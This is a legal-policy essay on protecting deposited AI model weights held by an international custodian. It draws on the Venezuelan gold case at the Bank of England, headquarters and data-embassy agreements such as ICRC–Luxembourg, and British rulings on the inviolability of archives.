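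The Court of Appeal dismissed Maduro's appeal on 30 June 2023. *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine* (Claypoole, Devendra and Taylor, 2023) reports that the court treated the one voice rule as a bar to recognising the Venezuelan judgments. This made the rule considerably stronger, because a British court would disregard a ruling by a depositor's own courts on who runs its central bank if the reasoning contradicted the British government's decision on whom to recognise as president.

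Guaidó's interim government had ended on 5 January 2023, and from then on Britain recognised neither him nor Maduro. The Court of Appeal held that the change had no retrospective effect, according to Macfarlanes' *Court of Appeal upholds application of one voice principle* (2023), so what Guaidó did while Britain recognised him still counted as the act of a foreign state. The ruling did not settle who could instruct the Bank in future, and the judges returned the case to the Commercial Court, the part of the High Court where it had started.

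### Maduro's capture and the talks of 2026

US forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, but the gold stayed at the Bank of England. Within days the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said that Britain still did not recognise the Venezuelan government and that the Bank had to decide independently, as Padinger reports in *Why Venezuela can't access $4 billion in gold*. On 24 June two earthquakes in Venezuela killed more than 6,000 people. In July Rodríguez asked for the gold in a letter to King Charles III, who as a constitutional monarch takes no part in such disputes.

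The government and members of the opposition-led National Assembly elected in 2015 then agreed to pursue the gold together. Central Banking's *Venezuela seeks gold return from BoE for earthquake recovery* dates their joint statement to 12 August. The agreement matters legally because the Bank had gone to court over conflicting instructions. If everyone with a plausible claim to speak for the BCV sent the same instruction, there would be no conflict, and Britain would not have to recognise any of them. The Bank would probably still want a court order to protect it from a later claimant.

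The plans for the proceeds are less certain. An opposition negotiator, Ramón López, said they would pass through accounts at the US Treasury and that international firms would audit the spending. bne IntelliNews notes that Venezuela's oil revenue already passes through US Treasury accounts and that Washington decides when to release it. If López is right, Venezuela's access to the proceeds would depend on the discretion of the US government instead of the British government.

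Britain has publicly confirmed only a diplomatic step. On 15 September it told Parliament that it would appoint an ambassador to Caracas but that this did not endorse any political faction, according to Reuters' *Britain upgrades diplomatic relations with Venezuela*. Even the Orinoco Tribune's *Venezuela & UK Upgrade Diplomatic Relations (+Seized Gold)*, which strongly favours the Venezuelan government, acknowledges that neither country announced an agreement on the gold.

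All the latest news comes from Venezuela. On 27 November the ruling party announced that a senior British official would visit "in the coming days", but Diario Libre's *Venezuela recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido en los "próximos días"* (2026) notes that the party gave neither a name nor a date. Three days later a party leader, Diosdado Cabello, described the visitor as a deputy foreign minister and said that a planned Venezuelan trip to London would wait, according to Últimas Noticias' *Cabello anuncia visita de vicecanciller para tratar devolución del oro retenido*. An opposition official, Alfredo Jimeno, also expects to meet the British government soon, according to Caraota Digital's *Confirman reuniones con autoridades de Reino Unido para desbloquear el oro*. His account makes talks more likely, but it does not confirm the visit or any release of the gold.

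If the dispute returns to court, the outcome may depend largely on how the judges read Britain's recent statements. They might treat Cooper's words in January as a formal refusal to recognise Rodríguez's government, a refusal that would bind the court. Or they might decide that Britain has gone back to recognising only states, in which case they would probably apply the Somalia test. Rodríguez would then have a strong case because her government runs the country.

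### How a host could block a depositor of weights

If a host state's foreign ministry declared that the host recognised a rival government of the depositor state, or none at all, the custodian would no longer know whose orders about the model weights it could safely follow. The host could do this without entering the building or touching the weights, so a treaty that only forbids searches and seizures would not prevent it.

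The risk is greatest in countries whose courts defer to the government on recognition, such as Britain and the United States. It is also much higher for depositor states with a disputed election, a recent coup or a government in exile. A stable state with a single accepted government faces little risk, because even a hostile host would struggle to find a credible rival to recognise.

Delay would hurt a depositor of weights more than it hurt Venezuela. The gold gained value during the dispute, whereas a model that nobody could update for seven years would probably be useless by the end. The host has good reasons for the one voice rule, since judges are badly placed to run foreign policy, and a state whose courts and ministers recognised different presidents would be hard to deal with. But those reasons don't give a depositor grounds to accept the host's opinion of the depositor's government.

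### Two governments, two instructions

Suppose States A and B have deposited a model that checks whether each is keeping to a treaty. The custodian may run the agreed checks without further permission, but it may alter, delete or release the weights only if both states consent. After a disputed election in A, the incumbents keep control of the capital, the army and the data centres that the model inspects. The challengers form a rival government abroad, which both B and the host state recognise.

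On Monday the incumbents tell the custodian to stop all checks. On Tuesday the challengers tell it to continue the checks and give B's engineers a full copy of the weights. B consents that afternoon.

If the host's courts follow the one voice rule, the challengers' consent counts as A's. Both depositors have then formally agreed to the release, so B lawfully receives the whole model and can study it for weaknesses, even though the people who govern A never consented. The joint consent requirement therefore protects A only while the host recognises the people who actually govern it as its government.

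The custodian has no safe alternative either. Obeying the incumbents lets a government with something to hide escape inspection, and freezing everything until a court decides also stops the checks, as the incumbents wanted.

### What a rule on valid instructions would have to settle

The depositors could agree in advance how the custodian should respond, starting with who may give it instructions. A treaty that refers only to "the government of A" could lead to the same dispute that trapped the gold, so it should name particular offices and register a cryptographic key for each. The holder of the old key would approve its replacement, with a waiting period of perhaps 30 days. This works for an ordinary change of government. After a coup, the custodian could confirm only that an instruction came from a registered key, not that the sender was entitled to use it, because soldiers can seize the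 key along with the ministry, or a deposed minister can take it abroad.

The rule must therefore also define what counts as a dispute. If any contrary letter is enough, B can pay a few exiles to write one and paralyse A whenever it likes. If the threshold is too high, whoever seizes the key controls A's share of the model. A reasonable compromise is to open a dispute only when a rival holds a registered key or an outside panel finds the rival's claim serious. Neither the host nor the other depositor should vote on the panel.

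During the dispute, the custodian should treat instructions according to what they would do:

| Instruction | Response during a dispute | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the agreed checks | Continue for up to 12 months | Both states consented before the dispute began |
| Stop the checks | Refuse during the same period | A faction could otherwise create a dispute to avoid inspection |
| Release or copy the weights | Refuse | Nobody can reliably undo it |
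| Alter the model | Refuse | A faction could weaken the checks |
| Delete the model | Refuse | The loss may be permanent |
| Move the weights | Allow only to a backup site named in the treaty | This protects them from the host without giving them to a faction |

Somebody outside the host state has to make the final decision. The depositors could use an arbitration tribunal or follow the UN General Assembly, which decides whose delegates represent a state. The General Assembly has an established procedure, but it has postponed decisions on Afghanistan and Myanmar for years, so a tribunal with a deadline would suit a model better. The treaty should also keep valid whatever the custodian did under the rule before the decision, much as the 2023 ruling preserved Guaidó's earlier acts, and protect the custodian from lawsuits over those actions.

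None of this will work unless it binds the host. The host would have to promise that its view of who governs A will not affect instructions to the custodian. In Britain, Parliament would have to put that promise into domestic law, because British courts do not enforce treaties that it has not enacted. A clause in the custody contract would probably not be enough, because the BCV had a contract with the Bank of England and the judges still had to decide who could act for the BCV.

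In the example, the custodian would refuse both Monday's order to stop the checks and Tuesday's order to release the weights. The incumbents could still lock the inspectors out of A's data centres, but B would know at once that the checks had failed. The depositors would also need to agree, before any dispute, whether the model should be deleted or kept in storage if the tribunal missed its deadline. Deletion would deny the model to everyone, while storage would leave it within the host's reach, as Venezuela's gold has been for more than seven years.

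## What headquarters agreements and immunity treaties promise

International organisations usually have a treaty with their host country that makes their property inviolable. No such treaty covered the Russian reserves in Belgium or the Venezuelan gold in London. The treaty typically keeps police out of the organisation's building, protects its property from the courts and prevents outsiders from accessing its files. Most of these treaties predate the personal computer, so applying them to model weights takes some interpretation, but two recent agreements with Luxembourg deal directly with servers and data.

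### Who can have these protections

An organisation that states create by treaty has the strongest claim to immunity, because its members accept its privileges when they join. Article 105 of the UN Charter, for example, gives the United Nations the privileges and immunities it needs in every member's territory. Such an organisation then normally signs a headquarters agreement with its host to settle the details. Governments rarely write these agreements from scratch. The UN adopted a convention on its own immunities in 1946 and another for its specialised agencies in 1947, and both have often served as models for new organisations, according to the Union of International Associations' *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988).

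A private body has only the privileges and immunities that a host state chooses to give it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law, and Swiss individuals still govern it. But states gave it tasks in the Geneva Conventions and gradually came to treat it like an intergovernmental organisation. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work for the ICRC, report in *Inviolability in the digital era* (2025) that it now has privileges and immunities in more than 110 states.

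A new custodian would have no such history, but some hosts offer a quicker route. Switzerland's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities and the Financial Subsidies* (2007) lists the privileges and immunities the country can grant as a host, including inviolability of premises, property and archives. Gavi, a Swiss foundation that funds vaccines for poorer countries, obtained a status of this kind in 2009.

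For a weights depository, a treaty between the host and the depositor states would be safer than a grant of immunity to a foundation, because each depositor state could bring a claim or respond with lawful countermeasures if the host broke its promises. Under a grant to a foundation, only the custodian could complain, and it would have to do so from inside the host's territory.

### Functional necessity

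Lawyers justify these privileges by functional necessity, meaning that an organisation should have the protection it needs to do its job independently, whereas state immunity rests on the equality of states. Raab-Gray and Marelli add the practical argument that a state can guard its data on its own territory, but an international organisation has no territory and so depends on its host to stay out and to keep others out.

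The principle helps a custodian whose job is to keep weights secret, because a single copy in the host's hands would defeat the purpose of the arrangement. It also limits the custodian's privileges. If an organisation existed to run a treaty checker, its privileges might not cover a commercial chatbot that it ran on the same servers to fund itself. The founding treaty should therefore define the custodian's task as storing, running, testing and moving the weights. A tribunal would probably interpret the other clauses in light of that definition.

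### The UN's convention and headquarters agreement

In its Convention on Privileges and Immunities, the United Nations (1946) set separate rules for buildings, property and files:

- The premises are inviolable, and the text makes no exception for emergencies.
- The property and assets are immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and "any other form of interference" by governments, courts or parliaments. This applies wherever the property is and whoever holds it.
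- The archives, and all documents "belonging to it or held by it", are inviolable wherever they are.

Some lesser-known clauses of the convention would also matter for weights. Section 7 exempts articles for official use from export bans, so a custodian with the same clause could take its disks abroad. Section 10 allows the UN to use codes and send sealed bags with the same protection as diplomatic bags. Section 18 makes UN officials immune from legal process for what they do in their official capacity, so a court should not be able to fine an engineer for obeying the organisation's order to keep a server locked.

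The convention has few rules on how a building is run. The United Nations (1947) signed a separate agreement with the United States for its New York headquarters on 26 June 1947, and it entered into force that November. US officials need the UN Secretary-General's consent to enter the headquarters district on official business. US law generally applies inside the district, but the UN may issue regulations that override conflicting US rules there.

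The agreement also requires the American authorities to use their powers to ensure that the district receives electricity, water and other public services. In a shortage, they must treat the UN's needs as equal in importance to those of essential US government agencies. A weights depository would need such a clause more than an office building does.

### The Bank for International Settlements and war

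The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel is a bank for central banks. Germany founded the bank in 1930 with several of the countries it owed First World War reparations, partly to handle those payments. They needed a place where none of them could easily seize the money. Under a convention with the founding governments, Switzerland gave the bank a charter with the force of law and promised not to repeal or amend it without their agreement.

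Paragraph 10 of the charter protects the bank's property and the deposits entrusted to it. It rules out expropriation, requisition, seizure, confiscation and restrictions on moving gold or currency across the border, and it applies "in time of peace and in time of war". A 1936 protocol extended the protection to assets that others hold on the bank's behalf. The bank's 1987 headquarters agreement with Switzerland covers its premises, its archives and any data media it owns or possesses.

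The BIS texts therefore specify what happens to property held for others and what happens in a war, both of which the UN convention leaves partly open. The articles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2011 provide that a war does not automatically end a treaty, but a war still gives a host many reasons to argue that a particular treaty has lapsed. Depositors of weights would benefit from copying the wartime clause, but they would have to rewrite the list of protected assets, which the BIS founders drew up for gold, currency and securities.

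### Data embassies and the Red Cross agreement

Estonia wanted copies of its most important databases abroad so that the state could keep working if it lost its systems at home. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to set up a data embassy there, which ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg* describes as the world's first.

A data embassy is not legally an embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg call the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations "not sufficient" for hosting data in the preamble to their agreement. The Luxembourg government went further in the bill it sent to parliament, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017), explaining that the Convention does not apply at all. A depositor therefore cannot rely on a century of diplomatic practice to fill gaps in the agreement.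 Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg, and the Chambre des Députés bill for that agreement contains the same warning.

The protections closely resemble those of an embassy. Luxembourg may not enter or search the premises without Estonia's permission, the equipment is immune from legal process, and everything Estonia stores there counts as Estonian archives. Luxembourg must also guard the site as well as it guards its own sites, and its government mentioned NATO's physical security standards as the benchmark.

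The ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg dates from 1 June 2022 and entered into force on 5 September 2023. Its text, in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l'Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), combines parts of the Estonian agreement with the wording of the UN convention. The agreement is the closest existing model for a weights depository, because it names data, software, servers, virtual machines and network equipment, and covers rooms the ICRC rents in a commercial data centre.

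Luxembourg also promises not to interfere "by cyber means", a phrase that neither the agreement nor international law defines. Raab-Gray and Marelli take it to cover remote access, disruption, alteration and surveillance. As ICRC lawyers they have an interest in a broad reading, but most of the experts in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, took a similar view of diplomatic archives.

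| | Estonia–Luxembourg, 2017 | ICRC–Luxembourg, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected party | A state | A private association with the status of an intergovernmental organisation |
| Protected data | Data that Estonia stores in the centre | Data that the ICRC owns, uses or holds, wherever it is |
| Data centre | Space that Luxembourg provides | Space from Luxembourg or a commercial provider |
| Remote interference | Not named, but communications must stay confidential | Expressly forbidden |
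| People | No personal immunity | Immunity for official acts, including those of contractors |
| Law that applies | International and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg law | The agreement itself and applicable international law |
| Notice to terminate | 24 months | Six months |

The row on people matters because a treaty that protects only a building gives a local technician no legal grounds to refuse a request from the intelligence services. In the foreword to *The Legal Protection of International Organisations' Data*, a study of UN data stored in China, Rogier Creemers notes that a 2017 Chinese law requires all Chinese entities and individuals to cooperate with those services. The ICRC agreement defines "expert" broadly enough to include a service provider's employees, and nobody may force them to give evidence about their work for the ICRC.

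### Are weights archives or property?

The UN convention's property clause covers what the organisation owns, even if someone else holds it, while its archives clause covers documents that the organisation either owns or holds. A custodian would normally hold weights that it doesn't own, so the archives clause suits it better.

A file of weights seems to count as a document covered by the inviolability of archives, because it is stored information and the main purpose of that inviolability is to keep information confidential. *The Legal Protection of International Organisations' Data* (Géry and Norodom, 2023) concludes that the UN's digital data is protected both as archives and as property. There is a reasonable argument that weights are different, since people consult archives to find out what was decided or discussed, whereas weights are more like a component of a machine, and nobody could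 learn anything about the custodian's affairs by reading them. Under the ICRC agreement, however, there is hardly any room for doubt, because Article 6 treats all data and installed software as archives.

Weights are harder to classify as property. Raab-Gray and Marelli describe two views of what counts as property. On the narrower view, which they attribute to the legal scholars August Reinisch and Gian Luca Burci, property means things and rights of economic value that someone can own under local law, including intellectual property. Lawyers have not settled whether anyone can own data in this sense. Weights are an especially hard case because an automated process sets the numbers and copyright usually requires a human author. Even if a depositor owned the weights, they would not be the custodian's property.

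The broader view requires only control, not ownership. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias suggest that an organisation controls data if it can, for example, access, modify, delete or transfer it. Raab-Gray and Marelli prefer the broader view because a strict ownership test would leave much of an organisation's digital equipment unprotected.

A control test could, however, penalise a custodian for good security. If the depositors keep the decryption keys at home and the custodian stores only an encrypted file on rented servers, the custodian cannot read, alter or release the model. A hostile host state could then argue that the custodian does not control the file, which is just a depositor's data on someone else's server. That argument should fail under the words "held by", since a bank holds a customer's locked box even though it cannot open it. But the depositors could avoid the dispute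 if the treaty expressly named deposited weights, whether encrypted or not, along with backups and modified versions of the model.

It would be sensible to claim both classifications, archives and property. They overlap in practice, and Raab-Gray and Marelli note that a server holding an organisation's files can be part of its archives and its property at once. The archives clause protects secrecy better. The property clause is useful for chips, cooling equipment and spare disks, which the host might otherwise requisition.

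Protection also depends on who deposited the weights. A depositor state could separately claim that its own property is immune from the host's courts, but a company has no such immunity and would depend entirely on the custodian's status. The host might object that an international organisation should not shelter a private company's property from the law. The depositors' best answer would be functional necessity, provided the treaty describes holding other people's models as the custodian's function. They could also cite the BIS, whose founders protected entrusted deposits without limiting the clause to government deposits.

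It is also unclear whether the place where the servers are kept counts as premises. Géry and Norodom think a UN statistics hub in China, with 700 square metres of servers, could count as UN premises, but they recommend that the UN and China confirm its inviolability in an agreement. Raab-Gray and Marelli think a room of dedicated servers could qualify but space on a shared cloud server probably could not, though the data there would remain part of the archives. No state has clearly endorsed treating a data centre as premises. The ICRC agreement protects the data centre under a separate article, so that protection does not depend on whether it counts as premises.

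### Five events at a weights vault

Suppose a weights custodian signs an agreement with Luxembourg that copies the ICRC's Chambre des Députés text, changing only the name. The custodian rents a locked room in a commercial data centre and keeps a treaty-checking model there.

In the first month, an investigating judge suspects that one depositor trained the model on stolen company files and orders a search of the servers. Article 3 makes the custodian and its property immune from judicial process. Article 5 bis exempts the data centre from search and attachment, and Article 6 does the same for the data. If the judge sends the order to the landlord instead, Article 6 still applies, because it protects the data wherever it is. Under Article 16 bis, the landlord's technicians need not testify about their work for the custodian. The judge can only ask the custodian to waive its immunity.

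The police then arrive without an order and cite national security. Article 5 bis bars anyone with administrative, judicial, military or police authority from entering without the prior approval of the custodian's representative. The article contains no exception for national security, so the representative may send the police away.

If a battery catches fire in the next room while nobody from the custodian is on site, firefighters may go in. Article 5 bis presumes approval in a fire, or in another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and "could constitute a danger for safety". That approval covers only entry. Searches are still banned, and a server that the firefighters carry out to the car park remains inviolable.

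A government might use the same exception against an AI model by declaring the model itself an emergency, perhaps because it had behaved unexpectedly in a test, and sending in officers to shut it down. The agreement does not specify who decides whether an emergency exists. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain the exception by the risk that a fire could destroy many customers' servers while the ICRC's staff were away, which supports a narrow reading. A weights treaty could remove most of the doubt by listing only physical dangers and requiring the host to call the custodian, film the entry and leave as soon as the danger is over. The ICRC agreement has no such exception for the organisation's own premises under Article 4, so a custodian that kept its servers in its office might have slightly better protection on paper.

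An intelligence service next taps the cable between the vault and the outside world. Article 7 forbids this, because it makes communications inviolable and expressly mentions data in transit and interception. If the service breaks into the servers over the network, it violates Articles 4 and 6, which cover interference "by cyber means". But the custodian may never find out. Article 11 obliges Luxembourg to warn the custodian of cyber operations it learns about, but a government is unlikely to report its own. The article also does not require Luxembourg to block attacks by others. Raab-Gray and Marelli attribute this to the ICRC's independence, which could suffer if it relied too heavily on its host for security.

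Finally, parliament could pass a law requiring every holder of a powerful AI model to give the state a copy. Article 6 bars interference with the archives by the legislature, officials or judges, and Article 4 does the same for property. Luxembourg would have to exempt the custodian or break the agreement. Its courts generally give a ratified treaty priority over a national statute, even a later one. British judges would apply the new statute unless domestic law already protected the custodian and Parliament had left that protection intact.

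The custodian could also leave Luxembourg. Article 14 exempts its goods from export restrictions, and Article 7 lets it send encrypted data abroad or carry disks in sealed bags. The agreement lacks the UN's clause on electricity. If Luxembourg provides a data centre itself, it must supply one in working order, but nothing requires it to keep the power on in a room the custodian rents from a company.

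### Waiver and termination

A custodian can waive its own immunity. Article 19 of the ICRC agreement lets the organisation waive an immunity if it judges, at its sole discretion, that the immunity would impede justice and that a waiver would not harm its interests. The ICRC's president or a delegate must consent in writing. This works for an organisation that protects its own files, but a custodian holds other people's models, and a host could put pressure on its director, who may live in the host country with a family. A weights treaty should therefore require all depositors to consent in writing to every waiver.

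The UN convention also provides that if the UN waives its immunity and lets a court hear a case, the waiver does not allow the court to enforce a judgment against UN property. The ICRC agreement omits this safeguard, and a weights treaty should include it.

The host can also end the agreement. Luxembourg may terminate its agreement with the ICRC on six months' notice without giving a reason. A terabyte of weights could leave the country in minutes, but the custodian would need somewhere equally safe to send it, and six months may be too short to arrange that. The ICRC agreement took 15 months from signature to entry into force. Estonia's two-year notice period gives a much more realistic amount of time to move, and the BIS charter is better still because Switzerland cannot repeal it alone. The UN convention binds a state for as long as it remains a UN member, unless the state joins a revised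 version.

After termination, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to the organisation's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that representative, Luxembourg must give them "the same level of protection as its own archives" until a legal representative appears. The Estonian agreement has almost the same rule. That protection would keep thieves away from a model, but a government is allowed to read its own archives. If the depositors disagreed over who represented the custodian, as two boards did over Venezuela's central bank, the host could end up holding the weights with no clear duty to leave them unread. The treaty should keep the weights inviolable until they have left the country or the custodian has destroyed them.

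### States outside the treaty

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The UN convention took effect for each member when it acceded, and the United States, which hosts the UN's headquarters, did not accede until 1970. A state may also join with reservations. China did not accept the section that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, so a custodian in China protected only by this convention could struggle to get a binding ruling.

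Outside states can reach the weights through the custodian's suppliers. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from service providers under US jurisdiction even when the servers are abroad, and a court can forbid the provider to tell its customer. If an American company ran the vault in Luxembourg, it could face a US order that Luxembourg's treaty would not prevent.

Article 10 of the ICRC agreement addresses part of this problem. When Luxembourg negotiates an agreement with another state on sharing data for criminal cases, it must make clear that the agreement does not cover ICRC data. The Conseil d'État (2023), which advises on Luxembourg's bills, warned that this promise could complicate future negotiations and harm cooperation with the EU and other states. Even if Luxembourg keeps the promise, it cannot control what another state, acting without any agreement,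 demands from that state's own companies. A custodian that keeps its own staff and assets out of the depositors' territory should therefore require its provider and the provider's parent company to do the same.

### Can an EU regulation override the agreement?

The freeze of Russia's reserves showed how quickly the EU can pass a regulation that binds a host. Such a regulation may conflict with a headquarters agreement. Article 9 of the ICRC agreement, for example, lets the organisation follow its own data protection rules in place of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Conseil d'État questioned whether a treaty between Luxembourg and one organisation could narrow a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and whether Luxembourg still had the power to make such a promise. It noted that the EU's Court of Justice had not yet decided whether the GDPR applies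 to international organisations with immunities, but it did not oppose the bill.

Most weights contain little personal data, but the same reasoning would apply to an EU regulation on AI models, export controls or sanctions. Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union protects a member's agreements with non-members if they date from before 1958 or from before the member joined. A custody treaty that Luxembourg signed today would not qualify, so a later EU regulation would probably prevail in Luxembourg's courts unless it exempted the custodian. The case for applying EU law is even stronger under the Estonian agreement, whose text makes EU law part of the law that governs it.

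International law would still bind Luxembourg to its promises to the custodian. The custodian could demand negotiations and then go to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision is final. It might win, but too late to undo any copying of the weights. The Estonian agreement sets deadlines for appointing the arbitrators, but the ICRC's sets none, so a host could drag out the negotiations.

The best solution inside the EU would be to make the EU itself a party to the custody treaty. Agreements the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states, and rank above ordinary regulations. Depositors would then have a promise from the body that could otherwise override the host. Such a treaty would take longer to negotiate, and the EU might want a say in how the custodian operated.

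### Orders from the Security Council

UN members must carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, their Charter obligations prevail over their other treaties. If the Council ordered states to freeze or surrender a model, a host would have to obey despite its headquarters agreement. The Council used this power in 2011, when it ordered every state to freeze the foreign assets of Libya's central bank.

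Article 103 can also help a custodian that belongs to the UN. Géry and Norodom rely on it to argue that national data laws don't apply to UN data, since the UN's immunities come from the Charter itself. An independent custodian could not use that argument, because its headquarters agreement would be an ordinary treaty, which a Charter obligation overrides.

The risk depends heavily on who the depositors are. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto a Council decision. If the United States and China shared a depository, either could block an order to give the model to the other. A depositor without a veto, such as India or Brazil, would need one of the five to block the order on its behalf. Once the Council has imposed a freeze with no end date, any of the five can keep it in place by vetoing the resolution to lift it.

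## What courts have decided about inviolability

Courts have rarely ruled on the inviolability of an international organisation's files, and no reported case concerns model weights. The closest rulings are British. They deal with documents and would not bind a judge in Luxembourg or Switzerland, but they interpret the kind of archives clause that a weights custodian would rely on.

### Documents the Tin Council gave to its members

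The International Tin Council was a London-based organisation of tin-producing and tin-consuming states. It bought and sold tin to keep the price steady until October 1985, when it ran out of money and left banks and metal traders with heavy losses. In one of the lawsuits that followed, two trading firms wanted to use Council documents against each other. The Council intervened to stop them, because British law gave its archives the same inviolability as an embassy's.

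The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd* in December 1987. The defendants argued that inviolability restrains only the host's government and courts, so even a thief could produce a stolen document as evidence. Lord Bridge disagreed, reasoning that inviolability exists to protect privacy and that a court would defeat this purpose if it let the thief, or anyone who got the document from the thief, use it in court.

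The Council gained little from this. The protection applied only if someone had passed on a document without authority and the recipient knew it. If a Council officer had authority to hand over a document, or reasonably appeared to, it was no longer the Council's. Documents sent to member states also lost their protection, because the Council was a legal person separate from its members and the documents became theirs.

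A depositor would be in a similar position to those members. Suppose a custodian gives State A a full copy of a treaty-checking model for A's engineers to test, and A keeps the copy with a contractor in the host state. If the host's police seize it there, they probably don't violate the custodian's archives, and A would have to rely on whatever protection its own property has in that country. The copy would be much safer in A's embassy, where it would count as part of the embassy's archives.

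The rule on apparent authority is also risky for a custodian. A host official could obtain a copy by asking the director and later claim to have assumed the director was allowed to release it. The treaty should therefore state publicly that no single person can authorise a release, so that nobody can reasonably assume otherwise.

### The leaked cable and the control test

The leading modern ruling on archives is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018). Between 1971 and 1973, Britain removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, and in 2010 it created a marine reserve around them. Olivier Bancoult, who chairs a group of Chagossian refugees, claimed that the reserve's real aim was to stop the islanders from returning.

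Bancoult's main evidence was a cable that the US embassy in London had apparently sent to Washington in May 2009. WikiLeaks obtained it and two newspapers published it. According to the cable, a British official told American diplomats that a marine park would "put paid to" the islanders' resettlement claims. The trial court ruled that Bancoult's lawyers could not treat the cable as genuine because an embassy's archives are inviolable.

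The UK Supreme Court held that the leaked embassy cable was admissible, for two reasons. The embassy had sent the cable to the State Department and other offices without restricting its use, and nothing showed that WikiLeaks had taken it from the embassy's own files. Newspapers had also published it. Bancoult still lost, because the majority found that the cable could not realistically have changed the outcome.

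Under Lord Sumption's test, a document belongs to an embassy's archives if the embassy's staff control access to it, regardless of where it is or who wrote it. A letter from a private company is therefore protected while the embassy controls it. The staff can control an electronic file directly or through the terms on which they passed it on. Lord Mance added that copies of archive documents must also be inviolable.

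This helps a custodian in two ways. Deposited weights could count as its archives even though a company made them, and so could its backups. The custodian might also be able to lend a copy on strict terms without losing protection. Lord Sumption left open which terms would be enough, since the embassy had imposed none. A court might not accept a bare promise not to pass the file on. The custodian would have a stronger case if the copy ran only with a key that the custodian renewed every week, because it could then end access by not renewing the key.

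### Must control be exclusive?

Most custodians would share control with someone, such as a company that runs the servers. Buchan and Tsagourias (2022), in *Hacking international organizations*, define control broadly, based on what an organisation can do with its data. Raab-Gray and Marelli infer from this definition that control need not be exclusive. According to a shorter version of the argument, the Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations*, data sent to a private firm for analysis stays protected, but data loses protection if the organisation gives up control when sharing it.

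Raab-Gray and Marelli also cite the Tehran hostages case, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found Iran in continuing breach of the rule on archives while militants held the US embassy's papers. They argue that the Court could not have found this if inviolability required exclusive control. The argument is weaker than it looks because the militants took the papers by force. Lord Sumption treats documents taken without authority as a separate case and extends protection to them because the rule would otherwise be ineffective. Someone who shares a file voluntarily is in a different position.

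Their practical argument is stronger. An organisation that hires a data centre usually signs a contract forbidding its operator to disclose the data, so the organisation clearly means to keep the data confidential. A court would probably accept this argument for a hired data centre, but it might be less willing to do so for a depositor that has its own full copy and can run the model whenever it likes.

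### When a model leaks

The public-domain exception in the Chagos case applies only when a document is freely available to anyone. If an employee sells a model to one foreign buyer, the weights have not entered the public domain, and a British court should still refuse to admit them as evidence. If anyone can download the weights from file-sharing sites, they have probably lost that protection.

| Copy of the weights | Likely status under the British rulings |
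|---|---|
| Backup on hired servers that the custodian can access and delete | Protected |
| Model that a depositor uses remotely on the custodian's servers | Protected |
| Copy lent to a depositor on terms that let the custodian cut off access | Uncertain |
| Copy given to a depositor without conditions | Not part of the custodian's archives |
| Stolen copy held by a buyer who knows about the theft | Protected |
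| Leaked copy that anyone can download | Protection probably lost |

Lord Mance said that the cable had lost its inviolability "for all purposes", but the ruling concerned a published copy. A host might stretch it to claim that a leak also ends the protection of the original weights in the vault. Even then, the custodian's building and disks would have separate protection.

Lord Sumption reasoned that the archives rule protects confidentiality, which leaves nothing to protect after publication. But even after a treaty checker leaks, its depositors still need the vault copy to stay available and unaltered. A custody treaty should therefore state that the weights remain inviolable after a leak. It should also stop a host from benefiting from a leak it caused, because Lord Sumption left open whether someone who breaches an archive and publishes its contents can rely on that publication.

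Both British cases were about evidence in court, whereas depositors would worry more about a defence ministry running the model. Lord Mance quoted the commentator Eileen Denza, who writes that a host that obtains lost or stolen archives must return them and may not use them in court "or for any other purpose". On that view, running a stolen model would be unlawful even if the host had not stolen it. Lord Mance found her statement convincing, but he had to apply it only to evidence.

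Governments might also claim an exception for national security. In the 1940s a defector took documents from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, and Canada used them to convict Fred Rose of passing secrets to the embassy. A Quebec court allowed the use of the documents, partly on the ground that a state has a right of self-preservation. The UK Supreme Court called the decision controversial but did not rule out an exception in extraordinary circumstances. A host state that had declared a model dangerous could cite the Quebec decision. The custodian could reply that the embassy's own staff had conspired against Canada, whereas the custodian was only doing the job the host had agreed to.

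### A later law against a treaty: the PLO mission

In 1988 the United States tried to close the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) mission to the UN in New York. The PLO had been a UN observer since 1974. In December 1987 Congress had passed a law that prohibited PLO offices in the United States, "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary". The UN objected that closing the mission would violate the 1947 headquarters agreement, and asked for arbitration under it. The US attorney general replied that the statute required him to close the office regardless of the agreement.

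The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the United States had to arbitrate. On 26 April 1988 the Court unanimously advised that it did, and recalled that international law prevails over domestic law. The Court did not decide whether closing the mission would breach the agreement, because the Assembly had asked only about arbitration.

Meanwhile the Justice Department had asked a federal court in New York to order the office closed. Judge Edmund Palmieri refused on 29 June 1988. In American law a later statute can override an earlier treaty, but only if Congress makes that intention clear. The new law did not mention the UN mission or the headquarters agreement, so he held that it did not apply to the mission. He also held that he could not order the government to arbitrate. The government did not appeal and the mission stayed open, but the arbitration never took place.

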